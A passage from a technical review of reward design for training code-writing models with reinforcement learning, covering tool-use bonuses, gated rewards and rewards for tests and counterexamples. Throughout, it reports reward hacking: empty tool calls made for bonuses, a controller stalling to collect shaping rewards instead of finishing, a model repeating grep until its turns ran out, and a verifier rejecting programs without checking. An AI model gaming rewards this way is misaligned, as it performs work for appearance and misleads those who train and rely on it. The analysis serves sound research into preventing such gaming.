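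### When the bonus becomes the goal

An empty call is a simple way to compare these rules. Suppose that a model runs code that does nothing and has no effect on its answer. Its expected reward changes as follows, if attempts without calls get no tool bonus:

| Rule | Model passes 30% of the time | Model passes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| PSRL, enough calls for the full bonus | +0.28 | +0.04 |
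| Poolside, the call that reaches the minimum | +0.40 | +1.00 |
| Poolside, any later call | 0 | 0 |
| Vissa and colleagues' status exercise, each of the first four calls | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Song and colleagues' adjusted bonus | +0.32 | −0.03 |

Shang and colleagues' filter leaves the reward unchanged, but it can also favor empty calls. A correct attempt without calls has an error score of 0.5. Adding one empty call that runs without error lowers the score to 0, which makes the attempt more likely to enter the training set.

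A bonus for exploration only has to make tool calls common enough for the model to learn from their results. After that, useful calls raise the pass rate, so the outcome reward can sustain them. If the bonus continues at full strength, it also sustains calls that contribute nothing. The status exercise has this fault because a call earns the same bonus for an expert as for a beginner. Poolside's minimum creates a strong incentive to make a few calls, useful or not, but none to make more.

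None of these systems lowers its bonus on a fixed schedule during training. Song and colleagues' bonus shrinks as the model gets better at a question, and eventually changes sign. PSRL's formula stays the same, but the model earns the bonus less often as it makes fewer mistakes. Zheng and colleagues dropped their tiered reward before the final stage of training.

A bonus that shrinks with success doesn't shrink on problems the model never solves. On those problems, PSRL still gives up to 0.4 for tool use in a wrong answer, and Song and colleagues' formula gives up to 0.34. If such problems remain in the training set, the model can increase its reward on them only by calling tools, however long training lasts.

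## How a model can collect testing rewards without finishing the task

Zheng and colleagues reward a python-stress call only once per attempt, however often the model uses the tool. A further risk of rewarding every test or edit is that the model may get more reward by continuing to work than by submitting its program.

### Eight rewards for careful work

Two students on a Stanford reinforcement learning course demonstrated this in 2026 with a small controlled experiment on repairing faulty Python functions. They left the weights of a code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, unchanged and trained a separate controller, a network of about 7,000 parameters, to choose among eight actions: make a small edit, restructure the code, write a test, criticise the code, revise it, inspect it, run the tests, or stop. Qwen did the writing. The controller received only 30 numbers as input, such as the count of failing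 tests, its last three actions and the number of steps so far. An attempt ended when the controller stopped or after 20 steps.

With the plain outcome reward, the controller earned 1 if it stopped with a program that passed the visible tests, and 0 otherwise. A second version deducted a little at the end for the tokens and test runs used. A third added eight terms to the outcome reward to encourage careful checking:

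| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Running the tests for the first time after an edit | +0.02 |
| Reducing the number of failing tests, per test | +0.05 |
| Writing a new valid test | +0.05 |
| Writing a new test that catches an existing bug | +0.10 |
| Stopping without testing | −0.05 |
| Repeating an action | −0.02 |
| Causing a syntax error | −0.05 |
| Writing too many redundant tests | −0.02 |

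The students trained five controllers with each reward, using different random seeds, and evaluated them on 29 problems not used for training updates. The problems came from HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python functions. The solve rates below are averages of the middle three of the five runs.

| Reward | Problems solved | Steps per attempt | Share of steps running tests | Share of steps stopping |
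|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 73.6% | 6.4 | 8–9% | 15% |
| Outcome minus costs | 78.2% | 5.2 | 8% | 19% |
| Outcome plus the eight terms | 0% | 14.5 | 31% | 4% |

All five controllers trained with the eight terms scored 0, although four had learned the task first. After about nine of the 62 training updates, those four solved 80 to 90 per cent of a ten-problem sample. Three had fallen to 0 by the 19th update and the other by the 29th, and none recovered. The fifth never solved a problem in these checks.

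A controller with a 4 per cent chance of stopping at each step would stop within 20 steps in a little over half of its attempts. In the evaluation, however, the controllers always took their most likely action instead of sampling one. This probably explains the exact zeros, because a controller never stops if some other action is even slightly more likely at every step.

At first, the controller got +0.02 for every test run after an edit, so it could collect the reward by running the same tests repeatedly. The students then limited the reward to the first run after each edit, but training still collapsed. The controller could still earn the reward again by making another edit, and it could also earn the other bonuses. The students did not remove the eight reward terms one at a time, so we can't tell which of them caused the collapse.

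### How small bonuses compete with finishing

The bonuses look small next to the reward of 1 for a finished repair, but a controller can collect them throughout its 20 steps:

| Repeated routine | Bonus per round | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, run the tests | 0.02 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Edit, run the tests, write a valid test | 0.07 | 6 | 0.42 |
| The same, if each new test catches a bug | 0.17 | 6 | 1.02 |
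| Write a test that catches a bug, inspect the code | 0.15 | 10 | 1.50 |

These totals assume that Qwen writes a suitable test every time, and they leave out the deductions for redundant tests. Even so, they show that the bonuses conflict with the task. The largest bonus is for a new test that catches an existing bug, so Qwen can no longer earn it once the program is fixed.

The reward for reducing the number of failing tests has a similar flaw, because the list contains no matching deduction for making more tests fail. If one edit breaks five tests and the next repairs them, the controller earns 0.25 even though the program is no better than before. Under potential-based shaping, the penalty for the first edit would cancel the reward for the second.

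The bonuses don't have to add up to 1 to discourage stopping. Suppose that the current program would pass with probability *p*. Stopping now earns *p* on average. Taking one more step for a bonus *b*, and then stopping with an equally good program, earns *b* + γ*p*, where γ is the discount factor. Waiting is therefore better whenever

$$b > (1-\gamma)\,p$$

With γ = 0.99, a common choice, and a pass probability of 80 per cent, any bonus above 0.008 is enough, and the smallest bonus in the list is more than twice that.

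In principle, the controller could have learned to collect bonuses for 19 steps and then stop on the 20th to get the reward for finishing as well, since it had access to its step count. But training discouraged stopping at nearly every step, and each controller trained for only about 4,000 steps, or about 280 of the longer attempts. That was probably too little experience to learn to stop on the last step. Running out of steps also carried no penalty, so when a program still failed its tests, the controller usually earned more by continuing than by stopping, which earned nothing.

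This is student coursework with a tiny controller, few problems and very short training. The controllers trained with the outcome reward still chose their actions almost at random, so their 73.6 per cent is a weak baseline. Asking Qwen once for a solution solved 79.3 per cent of the problems, slightly more than the best controller. The difference between the outcome reward and the cost penalty may be chance, because individual runs ranged from 69 to 79 per cent with the outcome reward and from 69 to 90 per cent with the cost penalty. The collapse is much clearer because it happened in all five runs, but the students tried only one set of bonuses.

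### The same stalling in a language model

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, observed similar behaviour in a language model with 3 billion parameters. The model repaired software projects with a command line, an editor and a web search tool, and had up to 15 turns before it had to submit its changes. The end of the attempt determined the main reward:

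| How the attempt ended | Reward |
|---|---|
| The model did not submit | −2 |
| It submitted without changing the project | −1 |
| It submitted a change that failed the tests | 0 |
| It submitted a working repair | +10 |

The model also received a reward of up to 0.4 per turn: 0.1 for the right format, 0.1 for a call that ran and up to 0.2 for the choice of tool.

A model that issues valid commands for all 15 turns and never submits gets a total reward of 6 − 2 = 4, while one that submits a wrong repair on its fifth turn gets only 2. A working repair would earn far more than either, but the model solved only about one issue in 500, so it almost never received the +10.

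During training with the rewards simply added together, the total reward kept rising while the main reward fell. The model learned to repeat grep, a text search command, until it ran out of turns. Sun and colleagues then introduced a gate, a condition that an attempt has to meet before its smaller rewards count. Here the model had to submit an actual change to the project, whether or not the change worked. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

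| Training | Submitted | Submitted a change | Solved the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Rewards added together, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Gated rewards, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated rewards, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

The gate prevented the collapse, but it didn't make the model better at repairing software. After 75 steps, about 71 per cent of attempts ended with a submission that changed nothing. Such a submission loses 1 point instead of 2, so it is an easy improvement for a model that rarely manages a repair. Long attempts also still earn more under the gate. A wrong change earns 6 in total if the model uses all 15 turns, and 2 if it submits on the fifth.

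Sun and colleagues also varied the condition for earning the smaller rewards. With no condition, the model eventually stopped submitting. It improved more slowly when the smaller rewards counted only for solved issues than when they counted for any submission. If a model rarely solves an issue, requiring a solution removes nearly all of the extra signal.

### Rewarding good reasoning only in correct programs

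A strict gate is more useful for a model that already solves many of its problems. In *Posterior-GRPO*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter code model with a reward for the quality of its reasoning rather than for testing. A model can earn either kind of reward without writing a correct program.

To score the reasoning, the researchers trained a second model on pairs of explanations. A larger language model wrote an explanation for each problem, then an improved version and a deliberately worsened one, for example with factual errors or missing steps. The scoring model learned to score the better version higher. On a separate set of 187 pairs from real attempts, it chose the better explanation only 58 per cent of the time, where guessing would get 50 per cent. GPT-4-Turbo did equally well, so the task is difficult, but a model in training could easily exploit a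 scoring model this unreliable.

Fan and colleagues therefore used the score only if the program passed every test. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{outcome}} + R_{\text{outcome}} \cdot R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

where the outcome reward is 1 or 0 and the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1. A wrong program sets the last term to zero, however convincing the reasoning looks.

| | Average on all benchmarks | LiveCodeBench, easy | Medium | Hard |
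|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 56.1% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| Outcome and format rewards | 54.9% | 58.5% | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| With the gated reasoning reward | 57.4% | 68.3% | 20.8% | 9.7% |

The reasoning reward helped on easy and medium problems but made no difference on hard ones, where there are few correct programs for it to distinguish between. The team also tried a softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, so a program that passed 90 per cent of its tests kept 90 per cent of its reasoning reward. Over the first 500 training steps, the softer gate did consistently worse on LiveCodeBench than the strict one.

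If every attempt in a group passes, the reasoning scores determine the advantages, and GRPO magnifies even small differences between them. The unreliable judge can therefore still influence training, but only by favoring some correct programs over others.

### What a gate would do to a testing bonus

Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a correct program, adds a bonus *b* if the model also ran a test, and gives 0 for every failure. A useless test then raises the expected reward by *bp*, where *p* is the pass rate. If failed programs could also earn the bonus, a useless test would raise the reward by *b* on every problem. With a bonus of 0.2, a useless test adds 0.02 on a problem that the model solves 10 per cent of the time and 0.18 on one that it solves 90 per cent of the time.

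This is why Song and colleagues' model could still earn its bonus with code containing only a comment.

The model can also still gain by testing at the expense of correctness. If tested attempts pass at a rate *q*, testing breaks even when

$$q = \frac{p}{1+b}$$

With the gate and a bonus of 0.2, a model that passes 60 per cent of the time without testing could start testing, pass only 50 per cent of the time, and earn the same reward. Without the gate, its pass rate could fall to 40 per cent for the same reward. The gate reduces this distortion, and a smaller bonus reduces it further.

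### CodeLift and the moments when an agent tests itself

A developer can also use the model's tests without rewarding them. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained software repair agents this way, treating each test run as a sign that the agent may have reached a useful intermediate version. When the agent runs a recognised test command, such as pytest, the training system saves a copy of the code and later runs the hidden tests on it. The result of the agent's own test never affects the reward.

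The saved copies divide an attempt into stretches. For stretch *i*, the advantage is

$$A_i = S(s_i) - b$$

where *S*(*s*ᵢ) is the score of the code at the end of that stretch and *b* is now the average final score of the other attempts at the same issue. The system ignores a saved copy if its hidden test results are the same as before. Running another test on unchanged code therefore earns nothing.

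In one attempt, an agent had to fix how NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, reads version numbers. Its first repair passed all eight hidden tests. It then rewrote the same line, and five of the tests failed.

| Part of the attempt | Hidden tests passed | Advantage from the final code only | Advantage with CodeLift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repair | 8 of 8 | −0.52 | +0.14 |
| Later rewrite | 3 of 8 | −0.52 | −0.52 |

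CodeLift therefore reinforces the repair and discourages only the rewrite. It can also lower an advantage. An agent working on aiohttp, a Python web library, added a check but forgot to import a name it needed, and later added the import. CodeLift gave the first stretch an advantage of −0.86, although the agent's final solution kept the same check.

The score *S* is the weighted share of hidden tests passed. In software repair, most hidden tests check features that already work, so an agent can pass most of them without changing anything. When the team rewarded the plain share of tests passed, the average loss for breaking something was 3.71 times the average gain for making progress. More than half of the positive credit went to attempts that left the share of passed tests unchanged. The model trained with this reward became worse than before training, and the team stopped the run.

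CodeLift instead groups tests that pass and fail on the same attempts, so that ten tests of one feature don't count ten times. A group gets more weight when fewer distinct kinds of solution pass it, and tests that every solution passes get none. In one example, a repair that got one of three behaviours right passed seven of nine tests, while another that got two right passed six. CodeLift scored the first repair 0.375 and the second 0.625.

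| Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, Python issues |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.0% | 12.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 34.6% | 16.5% |
| Weighted tests, final code only | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| Weighted tests and saved copies | 38.3% | 20.2% |

Scoring the saved copies added 2.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified (95 per cent interval 0.95 to 4.0) but only 0.3 on SWE-bench Pro. The interval accounts for variation between issues but not between training runs, and the team trained each version of this model only once.

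Another reason for caution about the 2.5-point gain from saved copies is that very few attempts may have had an intermediate stretch. Xu and colleagues count 1,047 of these stretches over 210 training batches, each with 64 issues and eight attempts per issue, or about 107,500 attempts in all. If the count is complete, fewer than 1 per cent of attempts had one, which seems very few to produce a gain of that size.

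Scoring these stretches separately changed the advantage from zero or negative to positive in 23.4 per cent of cases, and from positive to negative in 23.9 per cent. An agent that tested itself was therefore about as likely to lose credit as to gain it. This avoids rewarding empty tests, but it doesn't directly encourage testing either. If an agent never tests, CodeLift scores only its final code.

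### Which safeguards the tiered table has

Zheng and colleagues' tiered reward already prevents the kind of stalling seen in the Stanford experiment, because a second stress test earns no extra reward.

The table gives the extra 0.5 for choosing python-stress over other tools only when the program is correct, much like the gated reward in *Posterior-GRPO*. The earlier stage, which taught the model to run programs that read input, had more levels, with a pass earning 1, 0.8, 0.5 or 0 depending on how the model had used its tools.

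Among wrong programs, however, there is no gate, and a stress test that doesn't help still saves the model 0.8. A strict version of the table would give every failure −1. The pass rate at which testing breaks even would then be

$$q = \frac{(a+1)\,p}{2}$$

where *a* is again the unstated reward for passing without a tool. If *a* is 0.5, the two versions compare as follows:

| Pass rate without a tool | Break-even with the actual table | Break-even if every failure earns −1 |
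|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 38% |
| 70% | 21% | 53% |
| 90% | 46% | 68% |

If *a* = 1, the strict version would reduce to a pass-or-fail reward for attempts that use a stress test or no tool, and a useless test would earn nothing.

Zheng and colleagues softened the penalty for failures so that the model would try the new tool even on problems it could not yet solve, where a strict gate would provide no signal. They limited the damage afterward by setting aside the weights from the bonus stage and training the next model only on correct attempts. This discards the failed attempts that had earned the softer penalty, but it doesn't remove useless tests from correct attempts, so the next model can still learn to imitate them.

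## Rewarding what a test finds instead of the act of testing

Zheng and colleagues give the same bonus for a stress test that catches a fault as for one that could never catch anything. A developer can instead run the model's test on programs already known to be right or wrong and base the reward on the result.

A test can be bad because it expects the wrong answer or because it fails to catch an error. Given coins of 1, 3 and 4 and the amount 6, the greedy coin program answers 3, but the right answer is 2. A test with this input exposes the error if it expects 2, but if it expects 3, it is invalid and will reject every correct program. A test with coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 and the amount 63 is valid if it expects 6, but the greedy program passes it too. To tell these tests apart, the training system needs a correct solution to check whether a test is valid and a faulty program to check whether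 it catches errors.

### One model that writes both programs and tests

In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to alternate between writing a program and writing tests for it. Each test has an input and an expected output. A tool runs the program on the tests and reports the results, and the model then revises the program. Training used 11,151 contest problems and allowed up to three rounds of writing and testing.

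During training, the system first runs each test on a known correct solution. If the solution's output differs from the test's expected output, the system reports the test as wrong to the model and doesn't run it on the model's program. This keeps bad tests from misleading the model. After training, there is no correct solution to check tests against, so the system runs every test the model writes.

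The reward has three parts:

| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| Whole attempt | +1 for the right format or −1 for a wrong one, plus 5 times the share of hidden tests that the final program passes |
| Each program | For the first, the share of hidden tests passed; for later ones, the change in that share |
| Each set of tests | The share of its tests that the known correct solution passes |

The reward for the whole attempt goes to every token. The other rewards go only to particular turns. A program's reward goes to the turn that wrote it and to the testing turn just before it, while the reward for valid tests stays with the turn that wrote them. With *k* numbering the turns, the totals are

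$$R_{\text{program},k} = r_{\text{outcome}} + r_{\text{program},k}$$

$$R_{\text{tests},k} = r_{\text{outcome}} + r_{\text{valid},k} + r_{\text{program},k+1}$$

Suppose the first program passes 40 per cent of the hidden tests. The model then writes four tests, three of them valid, and its second and final program passes 90 per cent.

| Turn | Whole attempt | Own reward | From the next program | Total |
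|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 5.50 | 0.40 | | 5.90 |
| Tests | 5.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 6.75 |
| Second program | 5.50 | 0.50 | | 6.00 |

Jin and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that predicts the reward with a second network instead of comparing attempts within a group.

This way of assigning credit removes an incentive to write a poor first program. Such a program leaves more room for improvement, and the tests that follow can be rewarded for that improvement, but the first program's tokens are not. The program's tokens also get no reward for valid tests. If they did, training would reinforce code for being followed by valid tests, although the code has no effect on whether a test is valid. The rewards for successive programs add up to the last program's share of tests passed, so breaking a program and repairing it earns nothing extra, unlike in the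 Stanford experiment.

The reward for tests has a weakness, which is that a test only has to be valid to earn it. A model can earn the full reward by copying the public examples, which the prompt tells it to include. A test gets credit for finding a bug only when the next program improves. During training, the share of valid tests rose from about 50 to nearly 88 per cent, but this doesn't show how many were hard to pass.

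### How much the test rewards added

The following results are for the final program, with up to eight turns for the alternating models:

| Training | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.1% | 18.5% |
| Outcome reward, one program, no tools | 32.8% | 21.0% |
| Alternating, outcome reward only | 36.1% | 27.4% |
| Plus the reward for valid tests | 36.8% | 27.8% |
| Plus the reward for better programs | 38.0% | 28.2% |
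| Plus both | 37.7% | 30.4% |

With 25 turns, far more than in training, the full version reached 38.7 and 33.6 per cent.

About two thirds of the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning came from letting the model alternate and use the tool, while still rewarding only the attempt as a whole. The rest came from the additional rewards. On LiveCodeBench, the reward for valid tests made no clear difference once the model was also rewarded for better programs, but on CodeContests it raised the score from 28.2 to 30.4 per cent.

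With all the rewards, the model also broke no correct programs when it revised them. With the outcome reward alone, it broke some, 1.3 per cent on LiveCodeBench and 2.4 per cent on CodeContests.

Jin and colleagues also paired the trained model with the starting model, so that one wrote the programs and the other wrote the tests. These are the LiveCodeBench results after eight turns:

| | Tests from the starting model | Tests from the trained model |
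|---|---|---|
| Programs from the starting model | 31.8% | 33.8% |
| Programs from the trained model | 36.8% | 37.7% |

Better tests added 2.0 points with the weaker programmer and 0.9 with the stronger one. Better programming added 5.0 points with the weaker tests and 3.9 with the better ones. Most of the model's gain from training therefore came from better programming, although learning to test may have contributed to that improvement.

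The differences between rewards are small enough that chance could explain them. The team repeated the comparison eight times with another model, Qwen2.5-32B, and got 38.0 per cent with all the rewards and 37.1 per cent with the outcome reward alone. The standard deviation was about 0.3 for both, so that gap is probably real.

Since the model has to write out each input and its expected output, it can't test a program on 200,000 numbers. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a slow program can earn full marks if the hidden tests are small. They suggest adding stress tests with very large inputs and telling the model how long each run took.

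### Arbiter and the reward for a counterexample

An input generator avoids the need to write out large inputs, and a reference solution can supply the right answer during training. Deng and colleagues used both to train Arbiter, a 35-billion-parameter model that examines a contest program written by someone else. Arbiter can run Python and shell commands up to 30 times before it submits a verdict, a short diagnosis and, if it predicts that some input will make the program fail, a generator that prints such an input. The training system then scores the attempt using the hidden tests, the reference solution and the validator, which Arbiter has no access to.

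When the reward depended only on the verdict, the model largely stopped calling tools, and the share of attempts without any tool call rose from 45 to over 70 per cent. The training reward rose, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56 and 58 per cent. Tool calls probably fell because 85 per cent of the training programs were faulty, so the model could be right 85 per cent of the time by rejecting every program without checking it.

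The team replaced this reward with one that pays mainly for evidence. For a faulty program, the model can earn:

| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rejecting the program | 0.05 |
| Submitting a generator that runs | 0.05 |
| Producing a valid input | 0.10 |
| Breaking the program with that input | 0.75 |
| Naming the right type of failure, such as a wrong answer or a time-out | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 |

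The model receives a reward of 1.00 for accepting a correct program. It does not need to provide a counterexample for a program that does not compile. A diagnosis of more than 1,000 tokens reduces the reward by 0.05, but the content of the diagnosis has no effect on the reward.

Leaving aside programs that don't compile, a model that rejects everything and always submits a valid but harmless input now earns 0.20 on each faulty program, or 0.17 on average. A model that accepts everything earns 0.15. Both shortcuts earn little, and a counterexample is worth almost four times as much as all the steps leading up to it.

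The small rewards for those steps help when a bug is hard to find. If no attempt in a group breaks the program, the model can still learn to write generators that run and obey the constraints. Deng and colleagues subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so reward differences of 0.05 or 0.10 stay small.

The team measured how often the model could break a faulty program. The test set combined programs from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) with submissions to a Chinese contest site, the Universal Online Judge.

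| | Faulty programs broken |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no tools | 16.10% |
| Starting model, with tools | 40.61% |
| Arbiter | 62.67% |

Verdict accuracy on the USACO programs rose from 71.41 to 87.41 per cent. Arbiter attempted counterexamples for more of the faulty programs, and a larger share of its valid inputs made those programs fail. The test set includes 1,046 submissions that had passed the site's standard tests before a user found a counterexample. Arbiter found counterexamples for 50.7 per cent of these, compared with 31.5 per cent for the starting model with the same tools.

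A much stronger general model can do better without this training. GPT-5.5 broke 81.5 per cent of the faulty programs without using tools, but its output cost an estimated 29 cents per program, compared with less than half a cent for Arbiter.

### Slow programs and wrong programs under one reward

A reward for breaking a program doesn't specify which kind of test the model should run. In one attempt that Deng and colleagues print, Arbiter examined a correct program that keeps track of the largest sum in any square window of a grid. It first ran a stress test for correctness, comparing the program with a brute-force solution on 100,000 random inputs, and found no difference. It then ran a stress test for speed, in which 30,000 updates took 0.088 seconds, and accepted the program.

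Another program had passed all the official tests of a USACO problem about cows playing hoof, paper, scissors. Arbiter again started with a comparison stress test. The first version of the test was too slow, so Arbiter packed 2,000 random cases into each run, but still found no wrong answer. It then found an unnecessary loop whose number of steps was the square of the size of the largest group of cows with the same strategy. Arbiter's test generator put all 200,000 cows into one group, so the program had to run 40 billion steps and exceeded the time limit.

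Such cases were common enough to affect the totals. Depending on the benchmark, wrong answers made up 65 to 77 per cent of Arbiter's successful counterexamples and time-outs 12 to 30 per cent. Between 7 and 24 per cent of its valid inputs were at least a megabyte long, and on every benchmark this share was larger than before training.

The python-stress bonus, by contrast, steers the model toward testing running time even when the likely fault is a wrong answer. Under Arbiter's reward, a timing test is useful only if the program is too slow.

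### What an unsuccessful search proves

One valid counterexample proves that a program is faulty, but a search that finds none proves little, because the program may still fail on an untried input. Under Arbiter's reward, a rejection therefore earns most of its credit only if it comes with evidence, while an acceptance earns full credit whenever the program passes the official tests.

This makes acceptance attractive when the model has searched without success. Let *c* be the probability that the program is correct. If rejecting a correct program earns nothing, then accepting earns *c* on average, and rejecting with a valid but harmless input earns 0.2(1 − *c*). Accepting is better whenever

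$$c > \frac{0.2}{1.2} \approx 17\%$$

In the training data, 15 per cent of programs were correct. If a search exposes 63 per cent of the faulty ones, about 32 per cent of the programs that survive it are correct. The reward would therefore favour accepting every surviving program, even though about two thirds would be faulty.

Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when the model accepted a faulty program. In the calculation above, this raises the threshold from 17 to 41 per cent, so rejecting would become the better choice. The experimental results moved in the same direction. On hard USACO programs, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8 to 81.0 per cent, but the share of correct programs that the model accepted fell from 76.7 to 62.9 per cent.

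Which error is worse depends on the use. A faulty program that is accepted won't be repaired, and a good one that is rejected may be thrown away. The team left the penalty out of the final model.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses a simpler reward with the same asymmetry. The faulty programs come from a pool of 7,358, each made by changing a correct solution to a short Python problem in one place. Answering that a program is correct always earns 0.3, whether or not it is. A valid counterexample to a faulty program earns *r*, and anything else earns 0. If the program is faulty with probability *w* and the model's counterexample would then work with probability *h*, looking for a bug pays more only when

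$$w\,h\,r > 0.3$$

Before training, a 3-billion-parameter model produced valid counterexamples 61 per cent of the time. With *r* = 1, it should report a bug only if the program is at least 49 per cent likely to be faulty. If its success rate were 30 per cent, it could never gain by reporting a bug, even if the program were certain to be faulty. A weak tester can therefore learn to stop looking for bugs, which leaves it with no successful searches to learn from.

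### Keeping the attempts short enough

Rewarding counterexamples also made Arbiter's attempts longer. Over 50 training steps, the median length grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens, and the share of attempts the system aborted rose from 13.6 to 26.6 per cent. Nearly all the aborted attempts had run out of time. The median number of turns stayed at nine, so a limit on turns would not have helped.

Deng and colleagues therefore subtracted 0.6 from the reward of an attempt if three conditions held:

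- it had earned at least 0.9
- at least a quarter of its group had tied for the highest reward
- it was longer than three quarters of those top-scoring attempts

The penalty spares failed attempts and rare successes, so the model can still search at length when a bug is hard to find.

Applying the penalty at every step eventually hurt performance. The median length fell from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens, but the median number of turns also dropped from ten to seven, and the share of faulty programs broken fell from 62.3 to 59.1 per cent. The team instead applied the penalty only for three periods of 20 steps, each starting when the reward stopped rising.

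### The 2026 informatics olympiad

Arbiter can also help another model improve its programs. Deng and colleagues tested this on the six problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to write the programs. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 50 initial solutions for each part of the work. Arbiter reviewed each solution, and GPT-OSS-120B revised it until Arbiter accepted it or it had been revised five times. Only the finished programs counted towards the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem.

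| | Expected score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Initial programs | 240.49 |
| After one round of revision | 356.91 |
| After four rounds | 385.46 |
| Gold-medal threshold | 361.12 |
| Revision with the official judge's feedback | 334.6 |

The comparison with the official judge doesn't isolate the quality of the feedback. Each piece of official feedback used up a submission, so the method that relied on it could start only ten attempts per problem and revise each a few times. Arbiter's reviews used up no submissions. The team also did not equalise the computing effort. The result still shows that a model's own tests can be more useful than official verdicts when those are scarce.

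The most useful part of a review was the diagnosis, which the reward did not score. On 30 USACO problems, the team gave the revising model the verdict with either the diagnosis or the input generator. The diagnosis led to better scores in ten of twelve settings. Three competitive programmers checked 400 diagnoses and found 83 per cent correct. The diagnoses apparently became reliable because finding a counterexample usually requires understanding the fault. Where Arbiter had also submitted a counterexample, the counterexample worked for 71.6 per cent of the correct diagnoses and 10.3 per cent of the incorrect ones.

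### Rewarding a difference between two programs

A reward can also do without the right answer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, gave a model two programs for the same problem and asked for an input generator that would make their outputs differ. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the input is invalid or missing} \\ 0 & \text{if both programs give the same output} \\ +1 & \text{if the outputs differ} \end{cases}$$

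The training system only has to check that the input is valid and run both programs. If the problem accepts only one output for each input, a difference between the programs' outputs shows that at least one program is wrong. But many contest problems accept several outputs, so two correct programs can differ. Ma and colleagues excluded generated tests with inputs on which known correct solutions disagreed.

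A difference in output also doesn't show which program is wrong. To choose among many candidates, the team runs them all on the generated inputs and, for each input, gives a vote to the programs with the most common output. This fails if most of the candidates make the same mistake.

With 64 candidates from a 30-billion-parameter model, choosing one at random solved 62.8 per cent of an older set of USACO problems. Voting on randomly generated inputs solved 70.2 per cent, and voting on the trained model's inputs solved 74.5 per cent. On the harder OJBench collection, the trained model's inputs had only a small advantage over random ones, 34.9 against 34.1 per cent. The advantage was larger when a stronger model wrote the candidates, at 48.6 against 44.2 per cent.

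### Rewarding a program that checks outputs

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HarnessLLM*, trained a model to write a test harness, a program that generates inputs and checks the outputs. For a sorting program, the check might confirm that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. For other problems, the harness can contain a brute-force solution, which makes it a comparison stress test.

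Training used 12,043 pairs of a correct and a faulty program. A harness earned:

- 1 if the correct program passed and the faulty one failed
- 0.1 if the check was wrong or missed the bug, but all inputs were valid and at least one made the two programs' outputs differ
- 0 otherwise

The partial credit rewards finding a revealing input separately from writing a reliable check for it, because a model may manage the first before the second. But when no harness in a group fully succeeds, standard GRPO would reinforce a reward of 0.1 as strongly as a reward of 1.

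Liu and colleagues compared this model with another that had the same kind of training but wrote inputs with fixed expected outputs. Both had 4 billion parameters. The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench bugs each model exposed in programs from a model not used in training, first with a single run and then with 20 times as many tests. The extra tests came from new random seeds for the harness and new samples from the fixed-output model.

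| | Run once | Repeated 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expected outputs | 33.9% | 18.3% |
| Test harness | 37.1% | 42.5% |

Test suites with fixed expected outputs got worse as more tests were added, because one wrong expected output is enough to reject a correct program. If each expected output independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a set of 20 will be entirely right only 36 per cent of the time. A correct checking function doesn't have this problem, because it remains correct when more inputs are added.

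Even so, the harness missed or misjudged more than half of these bugs. It also wrongly rejected the correct program in about 15 per cent of cases. When it selected one of eight programs written by Qwen3-32B, the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved rose from 63.5 to 69.5 per cent.

### Valid tests first, bug-finding tests later

A reward for finding bugs gives a weak model almost nothing to learn from, because a test earns it only if it is valid and exposes a particular bug. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's tests are valid and 5 per cent of those expose the bug. Then 1 per cent of its tests earn the reward, and 85 per cent of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. If 75 per cent of tests were valid, the share of groups with no success would fall to 54 per cent.

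*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits training into two stages. At first, a test receives a reward of 1 if the correct solution gives the expected output and the test is not an exact copy of a public example. Once about 75 per cent of tests meet this condition, the test must also make a given faulty program fail. A model with 1.5 billion parameters took 200 steps to reach the second stage, and one with 7 billion took 40. With the stricter reward from the start, the smaller model received almost no reward for a long time.

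The same model also learns to write programs, and its recent mistakes supply the faulty programs for the tests. As it gets better at programming, the bugs it has to find change too. Its programs earn their reward only from the dataset's own tests. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had these results on TACO, a collection of contest problems:

| Reinforcement learning on | One program | Best of 16 according to its own tests |
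|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Writing programs | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Writing tests | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| Both | 12.3% | 20.5% |

Training on programs doubled the share of problems the model solved but hardly improved its tests, while training on tests improved both. A pass-or-fail reward for programs could not have taught the model to test here, because it didn't run tests while writing programs.

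The bug-finding stage helped, at least for the 7-billion-parameter model. When that model trained only on valid tests, its own tests raised the best-of-16 score by 0.9 points over filtering with a public test. After both stages, its tests raised the score by 3.1 points, to 39.4 per cent.

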